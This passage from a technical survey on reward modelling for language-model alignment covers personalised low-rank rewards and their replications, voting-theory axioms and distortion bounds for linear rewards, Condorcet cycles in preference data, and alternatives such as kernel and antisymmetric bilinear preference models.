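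The table gives the average accuracy for people in the training data and for new people. "Shared" means one reward for everyone. The PersonalLLM row covers the most varied users, and the TL;DR row shows results with 150 training examples per person.

| Data | Shared, in *LoRe* | Separate weights, in *LoRe* | Shared, in Lee, Kweon and colleagues | Their re-run of *LoRe* | Their own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
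| PersonalLLM | 86.4% | 93.8% | 90.4% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| TL;DR | 63.7% | 66.5% | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| PRISM | 62.5% | 71.0% | 60.1% | 60.0% | 61.8% |

*LoRe* kept a 4,096-dimensional embedding frozen and chose K between 2 and 50 by cross-validation. Lee, Kweon and colleagues trained a whole 0.6-billion-parameter model and tried K from 4 to 20. The best K was 12 for PRISM and 8 for the other two datasets.

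The gains on PersonalLLM are weak evidence about real people, because its simulated users fit the low-rank model exactly, with K = 10. On data from real people, Lee, Kweon and colleagues' method gained about two percentage points of accuracy. Some of this gain may come from a better training procedure rather than from personal weights. When they replaced their loss with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the shared reward's. They didn't test their model with the same weights for everyone, which would have isolated the effect of personalisation.

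The 71.0% in *LoRe* may be inflated by a bug that Eldagla and colleagues found in its released code. The code stored the chosen answer as plain text and the rejected one as a list, so the rejected answer reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks. A reward model could identify the chosen answer from its punctuation alone. Fixing the bug reduced held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. They write that private correspondence with *LoRe*'s authors suggests that the same bug caused the higher published accuracies. It is unclear how the bug would produce 71% rather than 98%, but Lee, Kweon and colleagues also found no advantage over a shared reward in their re-run on PRISM.

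The code had a second error. *LoRe* includes a way to keep the basis close to the original reward layer, but the code used a column from an internal layer of the network in place of that reward layer.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method mostly on simulated people. They used K = 8 for 84 people, each assigned two traits, such as a taste for concise and humorous responses. For PRISM they used K = 6, with GPT-4o playing the participants. On the first dataset, after ten answers from a new person, a language-model judge preferred the personalised response to the starting model's 83% of the time. An earlier method that also infers a distribution for each user got 80%, and an ideal-point method got 59%.

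They also recruited 28 volunteers, who each answered 15 questions to set their weights. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Each personalised answer was a revision of the default one, chosen from a large pool. Answers chosen from the same pool using a shared reward might also have beaten the default, but the study didn't test this.

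### Separating shared and personal preferences

Eldagla and colleagues isolated the effect of personal weights by writing them as

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is person u's deviation. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, fits both to people's choices and penalizes the length of the shared vector V w̄ and of each deviation V δ_u. Neither vector depends on the choice of basis. Setting every δ_u to zero after training then shows how much the personal terms contributed.

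On Community Alignment, the researchers used the frozen embedding to fit personal terms for 200 people, with a median of 225 comparisons each. These terms changed held-out accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. The three-point improvement over the original reward layer therefore came entirely from the shared vector. *LoRe*'s method did about three points worse than the original layer. It predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of held-out ones, so it had mostly memorized the training set.

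On both the Community Alignment and PRISM datasets, a person's own vector predicted their choices no better than a vector fitted to another randomly chosen person. Adapting the shared vector to new people didn't help either. For 60 people outside the training data, the shared vector predicted 66.6% of choices, compared with 65.4% after adapting it to five of a person's answers and 66.1% after adapting it to fifty.

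The result held for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. It also held when the researchers removed the penalty on δ_u, but this second check is weaker than it seems. If only the shared vector is penalized, the best solution sets it to zero and puts each person's whole vector into δ_u. Removing δ_u would then reduce accuracy to chance. In the check, removing δ_u hardly changed accuracy, so training must have stopped far from the best solution, unless the researchers had also dropped the penalty on the shared vector.

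The shared vector is easier to use than to interpret. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 people into two halves and fitted a vector to each. The two vectors had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores for held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92. Very different directions in a 4,096-dimensional space can therefore rank real answers nearly the same way.

### Planted preferences

A method that finds no personal preferences might be unable to detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues tested simulated people with known preferences. They first created 60 people who each liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. One shared vector predicted 52% of these people's choices, and vectors fitted to each person separately predicted 91%.

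This test was fairly easy. A single basis reward with positive and negative weights predicted 89% of choices, so most of the disagreement lay along one axis despite the ten concepts. The method was much better at predicting choices than at identifying people, and it matched about half of them to somebody else's true vector.

In a second test, the researchers altered the real PRISM embeddings. They divided people into two groups with opposite tastes along one direction and replaced each pair's difference along that direction with a planted signal half as long as a typical feature difference. With 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

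The planted signal was very strong. When a feature difference is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its component along any one direction is typically 1/64 of its length. The planted signal was half that length, which is 32 times as large. The test shows that the method can find a large split between two groups, but a real person's differences from the average may be much subtler.

### Why personal weights might not help

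People's preferences in these datasets may differ only modestly, and accuracy is a poor measure of such differences. A personal deviation changes the predicted winner mainly when the shared reward gap is small, and then the choice is nearly random. Suppose the shared reward predicts 67% of choices, and the shared gaps, personal deviations and noise all follow Gaussian distributions. If the deviations were typically half as large as the shared gaps, knowing them perfectly would raise accuracy to only about 69%. If they were a quarter as large, it would rise to 67.6%. Deviations estimated from data would help less. The null result is evidence against large personal differences that are linear in this embedding, but it is compatible with small ones.

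Too little data per person plausibly explains the result for PRISM, where most people made few choices. This explanation is less convincing for Community Alignment, because the people with the most comparisons gained nothing either. Still, 250 comparisons may not be enough to estimate small deviations. Several of those comparisons can also come from the same conversation turn, so together the 250 contain less information than 250 independent choices would.

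The embedding may also have lost the relevant information. It comes from a reward model trained to give everyone the same score, and features on which people's tastes cancel out do not help with that task, so training may discard them. Barreto and colleagues could not personalise a network trained on pooled choices, which fits this explanation. Eldagla and colleagues' measurements fit it too. They found a direction in the embedding for each of eleven concepts, such as confidence and safety, and calculated that together these directions spanned an effective 3.5 dimensions. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, so it would be hard to represent someone who cares about one and not the other.

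The planted preferences cannot rule this out, because the researchers built them from directions in the embedding. Blair and colleagues' experiment on political statements did show that a frozen text embedding can retain a lot of information about what divides people. But that embedding came from a general-purpose text model, and people disagree about abortion more predictably than about chatbot answers.

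A fairer test would train the whole network on Community Alignment with people's identities, then compare it with an otherwise identical network that gives everyone the same weights. Without that test, we can't tell whether people's preferences in these datasets are similar or the embedding hides their differences. Either way, a developer who uses this frozen embedding can predict choices as well with one shared vector as with separate ones.

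### How many dimensions preferences have

K ranges from 6 to 32 in these studies, but these values are poor estimates of the number of independent ways people's preferences differ. Most researchers pick the K that best predicts held-out choices. More basis rewards can represent more kinds of disagreement but take more data to fit, so the best K depends partly on the size of the dataset. Barreto and colleagues needed 32 learned features for simulated raters whose tastes had only 13 dimensions.

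Shenfeld and colleagues also examined the singular values of their PRISM table, which show how much each further dimension improves the approximation. The values levelled off after about six, and accuracy also stopped improving much at that point. But GPT-4o had simulated the choices from participants' written profiles, so the figure of six applies to those simulated choices. The participants themselves might differ in more ways, or in ways their profiles don't mention.

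In Eldagla and colleagues' experiment on real choices from Community Alignment, accuracy was about the same for every K from 1 to 20. This doesn't mean that people's preferences have one dimension, because if the personal terms add nothing, the data can't show how many dimensions they need.

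## Combining many people into one linear reward

Even a developer who knows each person's preference vector usually has to train one model for everyone. The developer then has to choose a single reward for people who disagree, and voting theory offers conditions for judging that choice.

### Voting with a linear reward

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge and colleagues call this problem linear social choice. The options are answers with known feature vectors φ. Each voter i has a vector θᵢ and ranks the options by θᵢ·φ, without noise. An aggregation rule combines these rankings into one, which some θ must be able to produce. Ordinary voting rules can return any ranking, but by Cover's count, most rankings do not match any linear reward once the options well outnumber the features.

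Ge and colleagues ask whether a rule meets two conditions:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every voter ranks a above b, the rule ranks a above b.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some θ can produce it, the rule returns that ranking.

The first condition is hard to object to, but the second is more debatable because it lets a majority with weak preferences overrule a minority with strong ones.

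Any positively weighted average of the voters' vectors is Pareto optimal. If z is the feature difference between two answers and θᵢ·z is positive for every voter, the weighted average of θᵢ·z is positive too. A θ that reverses a unanimous preference therefore can't be a sum of the voters' vectors with the non-negative weights that Harsanyi's theorem requires.

### A unanimous preference that the fit reverses

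The standard method fits r by minimizing the sum of a loss ℓ(r(b) − r(a)) over every voter and every pair in which that voter ranks a above b. Ge and colleagues prove that this can violate both conditions whenever ℓ is convex, nondecreasing and takes some value below ℓ(0). The Bradley–Terry loss, log(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), meets these requirements.

Their proof uses six answers, of which a′, b′ and c′ are near-copies of a, b and c. Suppose two voters have θ = (1, 4) and a third has θ = (−1, 0). (The published proof gives the majority the vector (1, 1), which would rank c above c′, but more weight on the second feature corrects this.)

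| Answer | Features | Utility for each of the first two voters | Utility for the third voter | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

All three voters rank c′ above c, but the Bradley–Terry fit to their complete rankings gives θ ≈ (0.42, 0.09), which ranks c above c′. The first two voters' ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the vector (1, 4) produces that ranking, so the fit also violates majority consistency. The fitted vector equals 0.02 × (1, 4) − 0.40 × (−1, 0), which gives the third voter's utility a negative weight.

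The first of the proof's three steps uses only a, b and c. Two of the three voters rank them in that order, and the third ranks them in reverse. If c has reward 0, the best rewards are 0.47 for b and 0.94 for a. Larger gaps would fit the first two voters better, but they would raise the third voter's loss by more than they lowered the other two's. Only θ = (0.47, 0) produces these rewards, so the second feature gets no weight, although the first two voters care about it most.

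Second, we add the copies, so each original pair now appears in four versions. The pairs made of an answer and its own copy have such small feature differences that they hardly affect the fit. If the copies are close enough to the originals, θ stays near (0.47, 0).

Third, we place c′ with slightly less of the first feature than c and slightly more of the second. Every voter prefers c′ to c, but the linear reward is lower for c′ when θ is near (0.47, 0).

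*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to a limited budget. When voters disagree along enough directions, large reward gaps increase the loss, which limits the length of θ. Within that limit, the fit favors the comparisons that reduce the loss most. These tend to be common or have large feature differences, unlike the single comparison between c′ and c.

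The Pareto violation depends on the linear form. If each answer could have any score, the standard fit would rank answers by how often they beat the others. If everyone prefers answer A to answer B, then A beats every other answer at least as often as B does, so A would rank higher. The violation also can occur only when there are more answers than the features can score independently, which means more than 4,097 answers for 4,096 features.

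The example shows that violations are possible, but not that they are common or serious. The reward gap between c and c′ is only 0.04, and nobody would lose more than 0.1 in utility from getting c instead of c′. Unanimity is also rare among hundreds of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the problem matters more when a few written principles replace the annotators. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model uses principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness to compare answers. A violation would then mean that an answer worse on every principle gets the higher reward.

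### A voting rule that meets both conditions

One possible fix is to penalize a reward only when it ranks a pair differently from the majority. Ge and colleagues prove that this achieves majority consistency, but that no linear rule that depends only on majorities can be Pareto optimal. Their proof uses a case where no θ can produce the majority ranking, so the rule has to reverse at least one pair. Whichever pair it reverses, some group of voters with the same majorities unanimously ranks that pair the other way.

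The proposed rule therefore also uses the pairs of answers that all voters rank the same way. It first gives each answer a Copeland score, the number of other answers that it beats by majority. It then fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the highest-scoring remaining answer that some θ can put in that position while keeping the positions already filled and every unanimous preference. This rule meets both conditions. It also ranks an answer first if most voters do, and never demotes a winner because a voter has moved it up.

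A linear program can check efficiently whether a suitable θ exists, but ranking m answers can require solving about m² linear programs. The developer also needs to know which answer the majority prefers in every pair, but most pairs in a preference dataset have one label or none. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating majorities from a sample, or first fitting a vector to each person's choices.

The rule also accepts any θ that produces the chosen ranking, so it leaves the sizes of the reward gaps undetermined. Multiplying θ by 100 preserves the ranking but makes every gap 100 times larger, and a KL-penalized policy depends on the sizes of those gaps. Two choices of θ that give the same ranking of the original answers can also rank a new answer differently.

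### Changing the reward class or the data

Hollender and Kraiczy looked for a way to guarantee Pareto optimality while keeping ordinary loss minimization. They prove that a more flexible reward doesn't guarantee this, since Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, under suitable limits on the size of their weights. The proof for polynomials uses enough answers to determine the polynomial completely, then adds a near-copy of one of them, as Ge and colleagues did.

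Better data can help. Suppose that the feature differences all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, and that at least two voters' vectors point in different directions. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the fitted θ then respects unanimous preferences in every direction, including those of answers outside the dataset. With such data, the loss from voter i depends only on the length of θ and its angle to θᵢ. If θ went against a direction x that everyone likes, a suitable turn towards x, keeping the length of θ fixed, would reduce the angle between θ and every voter's vector. This would lower everyone's loss, so the original θ wasn't optimal.

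A developer can rescale all the feature differences to the same length. Covering the directions evenly is much harder, because real answers vary far more along some directions of a 4,096-dimensional space than along others. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones, but they don't prove that any particular reweighting of a finite dataset works.

Majority consistency can fail even with ideal data, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable here. If 51% of voters share one vector and 49% share another, majority consistency requires the first group's vector, but it would require the second group's if 2% of voters moved from the first group to the second. A compromise between the two vectors may be preferable.

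### Enforcing the conditions by linear programming

In October 2026, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, added a separate correction to each answer's reward:

r(c) = θ·φ(c) + ε_c.

Their linear program finds the smallest total correction that puts every unanimous pair and every majority pair in the right order, with a margin of at least η. If the majorities form cycles, the method first drops enough majority pairs to break the cycles, but it never drops a unanimous pair. It needs one linear program instead of about m², and it works even if no θ can reproduce the voters' rankings. If the total correction is zero, a linear reward meets all the remaining constraints without correction. A positive total may mean only that η was too large.

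However, the corrections exist only for answers in the dataset, so a developer can use only θ to score new answers. A second version of the program therefore also penalizes pairs on which θ alone falls short of the margin.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on data from a deliberation experiment in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. They combined 500 of these rankings and used a frozen embedding with 768 features. The table shows how often θ alone reversed a pair.

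| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | All pairs reversed | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% | 2,979 |
| Smallest total correction | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% | 309 |
| With a penalty on θ's errors | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% | 722 |

In real data, the standard Bradley–Terry fit reverses the preference in only about one in 45 unanimous pairs. The linear programs do much better, but the comparison favours them because they were designed to get these pairs right, while the Bradley–Terry fit is designed to match how many people chose each answer.

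The test also measured reversals on the same rankings used to fit θ. If the embeddings are in general position, a linear reward with 768 features can typically reproduce up to about 400 unrelated rankings of four statements exactly, even random ones. Few reversals among 500 fitted rankings are therefore weak evidence that θ would match majority preferences on new statements.

### One vector for what a model does

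These conditions concern rankings, but people ultimately care about how the trained model affects them. As described earlier, Wojtowicz and colleagues summarize a model that chooses between pairs of options in one vector, its impact:

ψ = E[(P(z) − ½) z],

where z is the feature difference of a pair, P(z) is the model's probability of choosing the first option, and the average runs over the pairs that the model will face. Person i's gain over random choice is θᵢ·ψ.

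Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single linear reward can produce any impact inside the polytope of possible impacts. Exactly one vector θ in the span of the feature differences produces each such impact through P(z) = σ(θ·z). Impacts on the boundary, including those of models that never choose at random, require an infinitely long θ, though a long finite θ can approximate them.

Suppose a model faces two kinds of question equally often, with feature differences (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ann has θ = (4, 1) and Ben has θ = (−2, 1). They disagree about the first kind of question and agree about the second.

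| Method | First option, question 1 | First option, question 2 | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the total | 100% | 100% | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| Maximize the total, nobody loses | 75% | 100% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A random person decides | 50% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Fit to pooled, noisy choices | 55% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

### Harm limits

The second row adds the constraint that Ben's gain can't be negative. This constraint is linear in ψ, so the problem remains a linear program. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the solution also maximizes a weighted total in which people whose limits bind get extra weight. In the example, Ben's weight doubles, which makes the weighted sum of the vectors (0, 3). The options on the first question then score equally, and the limit determines how often the model chooses each one.

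A developer can set the limits in other ways, such as capping each person's loss at a fixed share of the most that person could gain, or making the worst-off person's gain as large as possible.

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how different ways of combining preferences would affect 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. Some annotators did worse than if responses were chosen at random, whether the model maximized total welfare, used a single reward fitted to everyone's pooled data, or followed a randomly selected person. Limiting individual harm prevented this but lowered average welfare, and most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people. The calculation used 15 features and assumed that the model would face the same pairs of responses as those in the data.

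### Strategic answers

Maximizing the total gives people a reason to exaggerate. If Ben reports (−10, 1) instead of (−2, 1), the reported vectors sum to (−6, 2), and the model always chooses his favourite option on both questions. His true gain rises from −0.25 to 0.75, while Ann's falls from 1.25 to −0.75. A harm limit doesn't prevent this, because it relies on the same reports.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a family of rules under which nobody can gain by lying. Each person's vector is used only to determine which option they vote for on each question, and an extra vote for an option never makes the model less likely to choose it. Exaggerating a preference doesn't change the vote. Voting against it can't help, because a person's total gain is the sum of their gains on the separate questions.

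Letting a random person decide belongs to this family, and a developer can reproduce its average effect with one model rather than one per person. But it can lose a lot of welfare. Suppose one person in a hundred would gain 1,000 from an option and the other 99 would each lose 1. The option's total value is 901, but a random person would reject it 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random selection can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total, though they found much smaller losses in their four datasets.

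They also show that the standard fit has the same impact as a rule that answers each question by picking a random annotator and copying a choice that person might make, noise included. The last row of the table comes from this result. If annotators made no errors, this rule would also belong to the family, so they could not gain by lying. The result assumes that the training and deployment pairs have the same distribution and that the model chooses with the fitted probabilities, but RLHF with a small β makes choices much more decisive. With β = 0.1 and an indifferent starting model, the 55% in the last row would become about 88%.

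### The worst-case loss from using rankings

Rankings don't show how strongly people feel, so even a sensible voting rule can fail to pick the answer with the highest total utility. The distortion of a rule is the largest possible ratio of the best total utility to the total the rule achieves, over all utilities that could have produced the rankings.

In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge and colleagues bound the distortion when utilities are linear. They assume that every preference vector and option embedding has non-negative entries that sum to one, and that each voter's preference vector is a weighted average of option embeddings. Without limits on the vectors' lengths, one voter's very large preference vector could make the distortion infinite.

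| Rule | Distortion with d features |
|---|---|
| Best rule that chooses at random | of order √d |
| Best rule without randomness | between order d² and order d³ |
| Most first-place votes, with m options and n voters | of order min(m, n) × d |

A simple rule achieves the d³ bound. For each feature, the developer picks the option that has the most of it. This leaves at most d finalists, and each voter votes for their favourite. Every voter gives at least one feature a weight of 1/d or more, and by the third assumption some finalist has at least 1/d of that feature. Each voter's favourite finalist is therefore worth at least 1/d² to them. With at most d finalists, the winner gets at least n/d of the n votes, so its total utility is at least n/d³. No option can have a total utility above n, so the ratio is at most d³.

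To see why randomness can't do better than √d, suppose n voters split evenly between √d favourites. Any lottery gives at least one favourite a probability of 1/√d or less. That option's supporters might value it at 1, while the other voters value every option at 1/d. The best total is then about n/√d, but the lottery gets only about 2n/d.

The bounds for the best rules don't depend on the number of options. This is useful in RLHF, where the possible answers are practically unlimited and many are nearly identical. Bounds for unstructured utilities get worse with every added option, even if it exactly duplicates an existing one.

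With 4,096 features, √d is 64 and d² is about 17 million, so these guarantees are very weak. They describe the worst case and don't predict typical losses. They also don't apply directly to a hidden state, whose entries can be negative.

In Ge and colleagues' setting, letting a random voter decide has a distortion of at most order d³. Wojtowicz and colleagues found no limit on the distortion, but the two results are compatible because Ge and colleagues' assumptions prevent one person from caring vastly more than everyone else.

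### Cycles and richer features

Majority preferences may also form a Condorcet cycle, so that no ranking agrees with every majority. Linear utilities rule this out only if there is a single feature. With two features, three voters can have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, so that majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Cycles add to a reward model's avoidable loss, which Dong and colleagues split into two parts. The split holds for any reward of the form r = g(φ(x, y)), where g can be any function. Let p be the share of people who choose y over y′. Let p_φ be the average of p over all pairs that φ can't distinguish from this one. Then

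avoidable loss = E[KL(p ‖ p_φ)] + E[KL(p_φ ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))].

The first term is the embedding loss, due to answers that φ can't distinguish, and the second is the agreement cost, due to disagreements that no single score can represent.

The avoidable loss splits exactly into the embedding loss and the agreement cost. On each pair it is KL(p ‖ q), where q is the reward model's prediction. Each logarithm in it splits in two; for example, log(p/q) = log(p/p_φ) + log(p_φ/q). The first part gives the embedding loss. In the second part, p_φ and q are the same for all pairs that φ can't distinguish, so p can be replaced by its average over those pairs, p_φ, which gives the agreement cost.

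In the earlier three-answer example, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each in two thirds of choices. If the two answers in each comparison are independent random draws, the lowest possible losses are as follows:

| What φ distinguishes | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only y₂ from the other two | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| All three answers | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

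In the first row, y₁ beats y₂ two thirds of the time and y₃ beats y₂ one third of the time. Since φ assigns the same features to y₁ and y₃, these rates average to one half, and the cycle disappears from p_φ. Richer features expose more cycles because they separate responses whose opposing majorities cancelled when averaged together.

### A lower bound on the loss

Dong and colleagues also prove that, for rewards whose predictions are not too extreme, the avoidable loss is at least

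2e + ½ℓ²C, with ℓ = log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

Here e is the average of (p − p_φ)². C is the probability that three random answers form a cycle in which each beats the next with a probability of at least ½ + δ, with less weight on cycles that contain a lopsided pair. To match such a cycle, the three reward gaps would have to add up to at least 3ℓ, but they always add up to zero, so the reward model must get some of them wrong. Because the loss is curved, these errors raise it by at least a certain amount.

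In the three-answer example, with φ separating all the answers and δ = 1/6, the bound is about 0.012, roughly a third of the true minimum. Preferences can also fail to fit any set of scores without forming a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, the majorities are consistent. But scores that match the first two results imply that A beats C about 69% of the time, so no scores match all three.

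Richer features can't raise e, provided they keep all the old distinctions. Dong and colleagues show that a lower bound on C rises as features get richer. But as in the example, the best possible total doesn't rise.

### Jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

Dong and colleagues measured the two terms on Jester, a collection of joke ratings, on rankings of sushi types, and on human judgements of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. They embedded each item with a pretrained sentence encoder, grouped the items that the embedding didn't distinguish at a given dimension, and fitted one score per group. On all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the dimension increased.

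Both trends fit the theory, but the theory doesn't explain why the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. The researchers appear to have measured the loss on the same comparisons they fitted, so overfitting wouldn't raise it at high dimensions. More likely explanations are incomplete optimization or groupings that lose some of the earlier distinctions.

A simulation alternated for ten rounds between fitting a reward and shifting the answers towards those with high rewards. The total avoidable loss rose over the rounds. Training the features and the reward together therefore doesn't necessarily balance the two terms well.

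These results also apply to nonlinear rewards. The experiments gave each group of answers its own score, without a preference vector, and the theorem allows any function of φ. A linear reward on the same features can do no better than the best such function, and its loss may be higher if the best scores aren't linear in φ. A neural network could remove that extra loss, but the loss from cycles would remain as long as the model gives each answer a single score.

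## Alternatives to a fixed linear reward

A fixed linear reward combines frozen features, one score per answer, one estimate of θ, and a numeric output layer. A developer can drop any of these and keep the rest.

### Trained features, nonlinear heads and kernels

As noted earlier, most developers already train the features along with θ, so the reward becomes

r(x, y) = θ·φ_w(x, y),

where w stands for the network's internal weights. The output layer is still linear, but training can change φ until people's utility is closer to linear in it.

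A developer can also keep φ frozen and replace the inner product with a nonlinear function. Take the student who wants a proof or a worked example but not both. If s is the number of these two attributes that an answer has, the reward

2s − 4·max(0, s − 1)

equals 0, 2 and 0 for s = 0, 1 and 2, as the student's utility requires. Neural networks are built from units that compute max(0, ·), so a very small network can represent this student. The developer doesn't have to know in advance which features interact.

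Kernel models score an answer by its similarity to answers in the data:

r(x, y) = a₁k(φ(x, y), φ₁) + … + a_m k(φ(x, y), φ_m).

Here φ₁, …, φ_m are the features of the m answers in the data, and k is a similarity function such as exp(−‖u − v‖²/2ℓ²), which is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for distant ones. Fitting the weights a is still a convex problem. A Gaussian process uses k as the covariance between the rewards of two answers, so it also estimates uncertainty, which grows with distance from the data. If k(u, v) = u·v, both methods reduce to a linear reward.

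All these models can represent interactions and thresholds, but they still give each answer one score, so none can represent a Condorcet cycle.

### What replaces the number of features

Zhu and colleagues' error bound depends on d, the number of features. A neural network can have billions of weights, many of which hardly affect the reward, so instead of counting weights, theorists measure the variety of rewards that a model can produce.

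The covering number is one measure of how large a class of reward functions is. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) defines it as the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within τ of one of them on all inputs. For linear rewards with φ and θ of length at most one, its logarithm is at most d·log(1 + 2/τ). With 4,096 features and τ = 0.01, this bound is about 21,700, and halving τ raises it by only 13%. For functions of ten inputs that are known only to have two bounded derivatives, halving τ multiplies the logarithm by about 32. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) identifies this growth as the central difficulty in extending preference-based reinforcement learning from linear models to kernels.

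The eluder dimension measures how long new pairs can keep giving a learner information. A pair is informative if two candidate rewards that nearly agree on every earlier pair disagree on this one. The eluder dimension sums the largest such disagreements, squared and capped at one, over the worst possible sequence of T pairs. For a linear reward, the sum is of order d·log T, because each informative pair determines part of a direction.

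A reward with a single nonlinear unit can be much harder to learn than a linear one. An example is max(0, u·φ − 0.9), where φ and the unknown vector u have length one. This reward is zero unless φ lies in a small cap around u. A high-dimensional sphere has room for exponentially many separate caps, and each comparison tests at most two of them, so in the worst case the learner has to search them all.

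Wu and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty of weight β, the total loss over T rounds is at most of order

exp(1/β) · (eluder dimension) · log(NT/δ),

where N is the number of candidate functions and 1 − δ is the probability that the bound holds. For infinite classes, a covering number takes the place of N. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) uses the same two measures when several imperfect sources label the data.

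### Convergence rates for deep reward models

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the error of a deep reward model without assuming that the network can reproduce the true reward. They assume that the true reward is smooth, that each prompt offers the same finite list of answers, and that the data compare those answers often enough to link them all. With d inputs and smoothness q, roughly the number of bounded derivatives, the squared error in the reward falls like

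n^(−q/(d + 2q)),

ignoring logarithmic factors.

With ten inputs and q = 2, the deep bound's exponent is −1/7, so halving the squared error takes 128 times as many comparisons, compared with twice as many under a correct linear model. With 4,096 inputs, the deep bound requires about 10⁶¹⁷ times as many, so it gives no useful guarantee for a network on top of a hidden state. The bound is probably loose. For ordinary regression, Charles Stone proved in 1982 that the best possible exponent is twice as large, which would reduce 128 to about 11, but even that rate is too slow to be useful with 4,096 inputs. Real reward models must be benefiting from structure that the theorem does not assume, such as pretrained features in which utility is already nearly linear.

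Clear preferences help. A policy that always picks the answer with the highest fitted reward needs only the order to be right, so small errors are harmless if the best answer usually leads by a wide margin. Luo and colleagues express this with a parameter α between 0 and 1, where larger values mean fewer near-ties. The policy's shortfall is then at most of order

(squared error)^(1/(3 − 2α)).

In the ten-input example, halving the bound on the shortfall takes about two million times as many comparisons when α = 0. That factor falls to 128 as α approaches 1. The improvement applies to any reward estimate, including a linear one.

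In simulations with ten inputs, two answers and 16,384 comparisons, Luo and colleagues tried networks with between 64 and about 20 million parameters. The shortfall fell as the networks grew and rose again for the largest, but a wide range of sizes did almost equally well. In a second test, they made 10% to 80% of the choices nearly random, and the shortfall rose with that share. This test used a network 64 units wide, while the theorem specifies a width of about a million when q = 2. The main experiments don't include a linear reward, so they don't measure how much the networks improve on it.

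### How much trained features help

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward together with its uncertainty. Two keep the embedding frozen, one adding a linear head and the other an ensemble of small nonlinear heads. The other two also train the network below the head. The researchers fitted each method to three preference datasets and tested it on RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers.

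The methods with a frozen embedding did worse when the embedding came from a general-purpose language model. They improved a lot when it came from a model already trained on about 26 million comparisons, and the linear head then got the highest score in most settings. The ensemble of nonlinear heads beat the linear head on only one of the three training sets.

The score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident errors, so it isn't the same as accuracy. But the result suggests that the features need training on preferences at some point, and that a linear head is then usually enough. Blair and colleagues' finding that a nonlinear map did worse than a linear one also suggests this. Training everything on a small dataset risks overfitting, and Lambert says developers usually pass over the comparisons only once to avoid it.

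### Comparing answers without a single score

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, drop the single score. They give each answer a vector v and compute the log-odds of choosing y over y′ directly from the two vectors. In two dimensions, with v for y and v′ for y′, the formula is

s(y, y′) = λ(v₁v₂′ − v₂v₁′), and P(y preferred to y′) = σ(s(y, y′)).

The scale λ ≥ 0 depends on the prompt. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of s, so the two choice probabilities add up to one. The score is also linear in each vector when the other is held fixed, so it is an antisymmetric bilinear form. With more dimensions, the model adds the scores from several such planes. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the form to an older generalization of expected utility that allows cyclic preferences.

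If both vectors have length one, s is λ times the sine of the angle from v to v′. An answer therefore beats every answer less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. This makes rock–paper–scissors easy to represent:

| Option | Angle | Vector | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0° | (1, 0) | Scissors |
| Scissors | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) | Paper |
| Paper | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) | Rock |

Each winner scores 0.87λ, so it wins 97% of the time when λ = 4 and two thirds of the time when λ = 0.8. Setting λ to 0.8 reproduces the earlier Condorcet cycle exactly and removes the loss of 0.038 that every single-score model has.

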